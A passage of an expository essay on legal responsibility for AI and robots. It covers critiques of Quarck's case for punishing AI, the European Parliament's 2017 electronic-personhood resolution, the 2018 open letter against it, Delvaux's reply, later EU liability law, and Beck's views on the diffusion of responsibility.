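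Spilgies objects that Quarck assumes what he has to prove. An unpunished act damages trust in a rule only if people regard whoever did it as capable of challenging the rule. Quarck's reasoning, Spilgies says, could equally "justify" punishing young children. This is a strong objection, and Beck's use of admissible risk suggests another. If society has knowingly accepted that self-driving cars will occasionally injure someone, and everyone involved has taken the required care, the accident breaks no rule that punishment would need to defend. Quarck would have to show why punishment is still needed.

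Spilgies also accuses Quarck of changing his account of the machine to suit his argument. Quarck describes AI as programmable when he wants to allay fears of disaster, undetermined when he wants it to be culpable, and programmable again when he recommends reprogramming as an especially effective punishment. Spilgies is right that Quarck is inconsistent about guilt, but he goes too far in claiming that an inherently unpredictable system cannot be reprogrammed. Developers regularly retrain systems whose individual outputs they cannot predict, even if the results are imperfect.

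At the end of the book, Quarck allows that a sanction against an AI might not be a criminal punishment after all, because the AI would not be an equal member of society and its wrongdoing would therefore weigh less. He suggests instead a special kind of sanction, or something like the preventive measures that German courts can order against dangerous offenders who are not culpable, such as confinement in a psychiatric hospital. Spilgies thinks this abandons the book's main thesis. It also brings Quarck close to Gless and Weigend, who accepted that the state could control a dangerous machine without blaming it.

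## The European Parliament's 2017 resolution, the 2018 dispute and what followed

On 16 February 2017, three months before Beck's talk in Würzburg, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robots. The resolution brought the electronic person to public attention. Parliament had asked for a study of the idea, but many people came to believe that it had proposed creating electronic persons. Parliament cannot introduce EU legislation itself, so it used its right to request a proposal from the European Commission, which may refuse but has to give reasons.

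### What Parliament asked for

In the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), members requested a directive on legal questions that robots and AI would foreseeably raise over the next 10 to 15 years. They wanted the Commission to consider "all possible legal solutions" to the liability problem, and listed six in paragraph 59:

- compulsory insurance for certain kinds of robot, which producers or owners would take out
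- a compensation fund that would do more than cover uninsured damage
- limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a fund or jointly insure the robot
- either one general fund or a fund for each category of robot, with one-off or regular contributions
- a registration number through which anyone could look up a robot's fund
- "in the long run", a legal status that would make at least the most sophisticated robots electronic persons, responsible for making good the damage they cause

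The last item, paragraph 59(f), caused most of the later dispute. In paragraph 56, Parliament says that for now a human, not a robot, must be responsible. It would divide liability among the people involved according to the instructions they gave and the robot's autonomy, so the longer someone had trained a robot, the more liable they would be.

An annex setting out what Parliament wanted in the directive includes compulsory insurance, a fund for uninsured cases and an EU-wide register, but not electronic personhood. This is good evidence that Parliament wanted the Commission to legislate on insurance and only to consider personhood.

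In the preamble, members argued that the question was worth studying because the traditional rules no longer identify who has to pay once a robot makes autonomous decisions. Their argument resembles Beck's idea of the diffusion of responsibility, but it is overstated, because they also acknowledged that the law could hold manufacturers, operators, owners or users strictly liable, and somebody would then have to pay.

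Parliament's own publications give different counts of the vote. The European Parliament's (2017) press release from the same day gives 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), a summary in its legislative database, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. On either count, members voted in favour by more than three to one.

### Comparison with Beck's design

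Several of these tools resemble parts of Beck's electronic person. Both designs have a fund and a public register that shows the extent of the fund's liability. The contributors to the fund are nearly the same, except that Parliament lists the owner where Beck lists the seller.

In Beck's lecture, however, the fund and the register are part of the concept of the electronic person, while Parliament presents them as measures that could work without it. Under Parliament's approach, the car in the taxi case could have a registration number and a fund of 400,000 euros and still legally be a thing.

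The two designs also limit liability differently. Beck keeps recourse against any contributor whose mistake the victim can prove, whereas Parliament asked the Commission to consider limiting the contributors' liability. But in paragraph 52 Parliament also says that, except for property damage, the law should not reduce compensation merely because a machine caused the harm. The pedestrian, B, has bodily injuries, so on a natural reading a fund of 400,000 euros could not cap B's claim for 900,000. Parliament does not settle who would pay the remaining 500,000, although compulsory insurance would be the obvious source.

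Parliament's version of the status is narrower in one respect than the one Beck described in her lecture in Japan. Its description of a smart robot requires "at least a minor physical support", so the radiologist's diagnostic program would probably not qualify.

These similarities do not show that Parliament borrowed from Beck. Neither she nor the green paper suggestion she worked on appears in the resolution, and Parliament expressly compares its insurance scheme and fund with those for motor vehicles. Anyone starting from car insurance might have produced much the same list. Beck gave the resolution little attention. In the chapter that grew out of her Würzburg talk, she cites Parliament's legal affairs committee only in a footnote.

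### The open letter

The opposition came together in spring 2018 around Nathalie Nevejans, who taught law at the University of Artois and sat on the ethics committee of the French research organisation CNRS. In *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, Nevejans (2018) warned colleagues that the Commission was drafting its first strategy on AI and robotics and might include legal personality for autonomous robots. She asked them to sign a letter opposing such a status.

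TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) dates the letter to 5 April and puts the number of signatories at 156. By 8 June there were 257, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), written by a signatory at Utrecht University. The signatories included specialists in AI, robotics, law and ethics.

The signatories supported EU rules on robots but objected to paragraph 59(f), and above all to the belief that victims could never prove who was liable. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* quotes their view that this belief rested on "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots". They also blamed science fiction and sensational press announcements.

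The rest of their case was legal. UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reproduces the letter, which considers three existing models for a robot's status and rejects each of them:

- A robot with the status of a human being would have human rights, such as dignity and citizenship, which would conflict with the rights of actual humans.
- A robot could not have the status of a company, because a company has people behind it who represent and direct it.
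- A trust, an arrangement in which one person manages property for the benefit of another, would be complicated, would still need a human trustee and would not solve the liability problem.

The human rights argument does not affect Beck's proposal much, because her electronic person has only the rights it needs to hold money and take part in legal dealings. The signatories mention a robot's right to remuneration as an absurd consequence. Beck did suggest that a machine might earn a wage, but the wage would go into the fund for victims.

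The comparison with companies is more awkward for Beck because she names nobody in her slides to act for the machine, although requiring a human representative would fill that gap. A robot also has people behind it, namely the manufacturer, the programmer and the user, and they pay under her design.

All three arguments depend on the assumption that a new legal status has to follow an existing model, but lawmakers could stipulate one that does not. They could take the separate assets from company law, leave out the rest and add a duty to insure. The signatories' point about proof matters more to whether this would be worth the trouble, because an electronic person adds little if victims can usually find a liable human.

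According to RENFORCE Blog, the lawyers Roeland de Bruijn and Madeleine de Cock Buning made a similar point at a seminar in Utrecht in May 2018, suggesting that one could still trace the human involvement in what a robot does. That only partly answers Beck. In the taxi case everyone knows that the programmer, P, wrote the code, but it is hard to prove that he should have written it differently.

RENFORCE Blog also objects to Parliament's definition of autonomy as the ability to take and carry out decisions "independently of external control or influence", because somebody has to build every robot and even a very simple program could be said to take decisions. It reports that Sybe de Vries questioned at the seminar whether the EU had the power to create a new kind of legal person. The EU might rely on its power to harmonise laws for the internal market, but an entirely new civil law regime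 for robots would be hard to create on that basis.

Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield who signed the letter, told the business publication Raconteur that the status could let manufacturers "slime out of their responsibilities" to consumers and victims. Parliament had invited this criticism by listing limited liability alongside that status.

### Delvaux's reply

Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg Social Democrat who had steered the resolution through Parliament, answered on 13 April 2018. In *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, Hansens reports that she complained the experts had read only part of her text, although some of them had apparently contributed to the work behind it. She said Parliament had never meant to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status.

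The annex and paragraph 56 support her. The signatories had quoted paragraph 59(f) accurately, but Nevejans's call for signatures overstated the resolution by describing it as proposing legal personality for robots. The signatories still had reason to object before the Commission published its strategy, since a study can be the first step towards a law.

Delvaux did not defend electronic personhood as the best answer either. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019) says her aim was to start a discussion about liability. She told the press she preferred to hold liable whoever was best placed to prevent the risk, an approach Parliament had also asked the Commission to assess. In the taxi case, that would probably be the manufacturer, H, which can improve the sensors on every car. The taxi driver, A, can do little about the sensors, though he can reduce the risk by not watching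 films. B would have a single defendant, as under Beck's scheme, but it would be an existing company with its own assets.

### What EU law did instead

The European Commission did not create electronic persons. In March 2018, before the letter, it had invited applications for an expert group on the existing liability rules (European Commission, 2018). In its November 2019 report, the group concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, because existing persons or bodies could and should answer for any harm they caused.

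Parliament came to the same view. In its October 2020 resolution on civil liability for AI, it called legal personality for AI systems unnecessary and asked for strict liability for the operators of high-risk systems, with compulsory insurance. It suggested a limit of two million euros for death or bodily injury. B's 900,000 euros would have been within that limit if lawmakers had classed the taxi as high-risk.

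The Commission took a milder approach in its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive. Victims would have had to show that somebody was at fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

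The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 did become law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Software, including AI, now counts as a product. The manufacturer is liable for a defect even if nobody was negligent. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, provided the victim shows that this is likely. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after the sale when they judge whether it is defective. This partly answers Beck's old complaint that product liability did not suit machines that change in use.

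B could therefore argue that a car that cannot detect a lorry is defective, without showing what P did wrong. H might still avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless national law excludes that defence. The defence matters less to B, who can rely on the keeper's strict liability, than to a patient injured by a care robot. Some of the gap that Beck wanted to fill therefore remains.

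### Beck during and after the dispute

Beck was not a prominent participant in the dispute, and it is unclear whether she signed the letter. She addressed electronic personhood in a lecture on 4 July 2018, three months after the letter appeared. Under possible solutions, she first lists those who might bear more responsibility, from the programmer and the clinic to insurers and, with a question mark, society. On a slide about electronic personhood, she then asks whether the law can create such a status, whether it makes sense to do so, and what its conditions, legal consequences and social consequences are. She leaves all five questions open on the slides and does not return to the subject in her summary. The summary ends with the human in the loop, who she thinks will often be wrongly held responsible under existing concepts of responsibility.

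She was more direct about the purpose of the idea in the Swiss magazine Horizons. The article is undated but mentions the open letter, so it dates from April 2018 or later. Alongside her remark about accidents that go unpunished, it reports that she wants clear civil liability rules so that injured people can be compensated, and that she and other researchers are discussing e-persons for this reason. She also wants society to decide whether and where to use AI before worrying about punishing robots.

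This falls short of a recommendation. The article describes one possible e-person, backed by compulsory deposits from manufacturers, owners and operators. This is close to Beck's fund, but the article does not attribute the description to her. It ends with a guess by the journalist, Claudia Hoffmann, which is also not attributed to Beck, that the letter's signatories probably feared slower innovation as well.

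Beck's 2020 article on the diffusion of criminal responsibility, the source of the taxi case, does not contain the term "electronic person", but she considers it conceivable to assign responsibility to systems or groups. The law could set conditions in advance for using a machine and provide compensation afterwards through insurance or "collective addressees of liability" (*kollektive Haftungsadressaten*). Such an addressee could be an electronic person, a company or a pool of manufacturers, and she does not choose between them. She considers such solutions better placed in public and civil law than in criminal law.

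But she does not want to leave everything to those fields. Compensation may not fully settle an injury for the victim, and a serious injury may shake people's confidence that the rules still apply. Criminal convictions communicate those rules in a way she thinks other areas of law cannot match. If criminal law played no part, society would have to find another way to communicate them. This view is more worried than the remark in Horizons suggests, but the two are compatible, since she can accept that a particular accident goes unpunished and still doubt that all accidents should.

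Deciding whom the courts should convict is harder. Beck rules out holding the human in the loop responsible for the machine by default. She suggests that criminal liability might sometimes be based on creating a dangerous situation instead of on a specific act, or might depend on a person's interests or position of power. In the taxi case, that could shift attention from P and A to the managers at H who decided how much testing was enough. But the managers may also have taken every precaution the law required, and convicting them would then seem hard to reconcile with admissible risk.

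Beck leaves such a reconstruction to the legislature and asks whether it is possible at all and how it would affect the rest of criminal law. In her view, a purely functional criminal law, which gave up or reduced individual responsibility, would be hard to reconcile with the German legal system and its guarantee of human dignity.

In the same article, Beck discusses machines that prevent people from breaking the law, such as a car that refuses to drive through a red light. She thinks it would make even less sense to hold users fully responsible when such a system fails, since its purpose is to stop violations. She also wonders whether rules lose some of their force if people obey them only because a machine leaves them no choice. The machine would have to recognise legitimate exceptions, such as crossing an empty junction on red to save a badly injured passenger.

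Beck's later work still deals with responsibility for what machines do. KrimDok lists an article on how learning systems diffuse individual legal responsibility among her newest publications. She also returned to the human in the loop in her 2024 chapter with Barlag on autonomous weapons.
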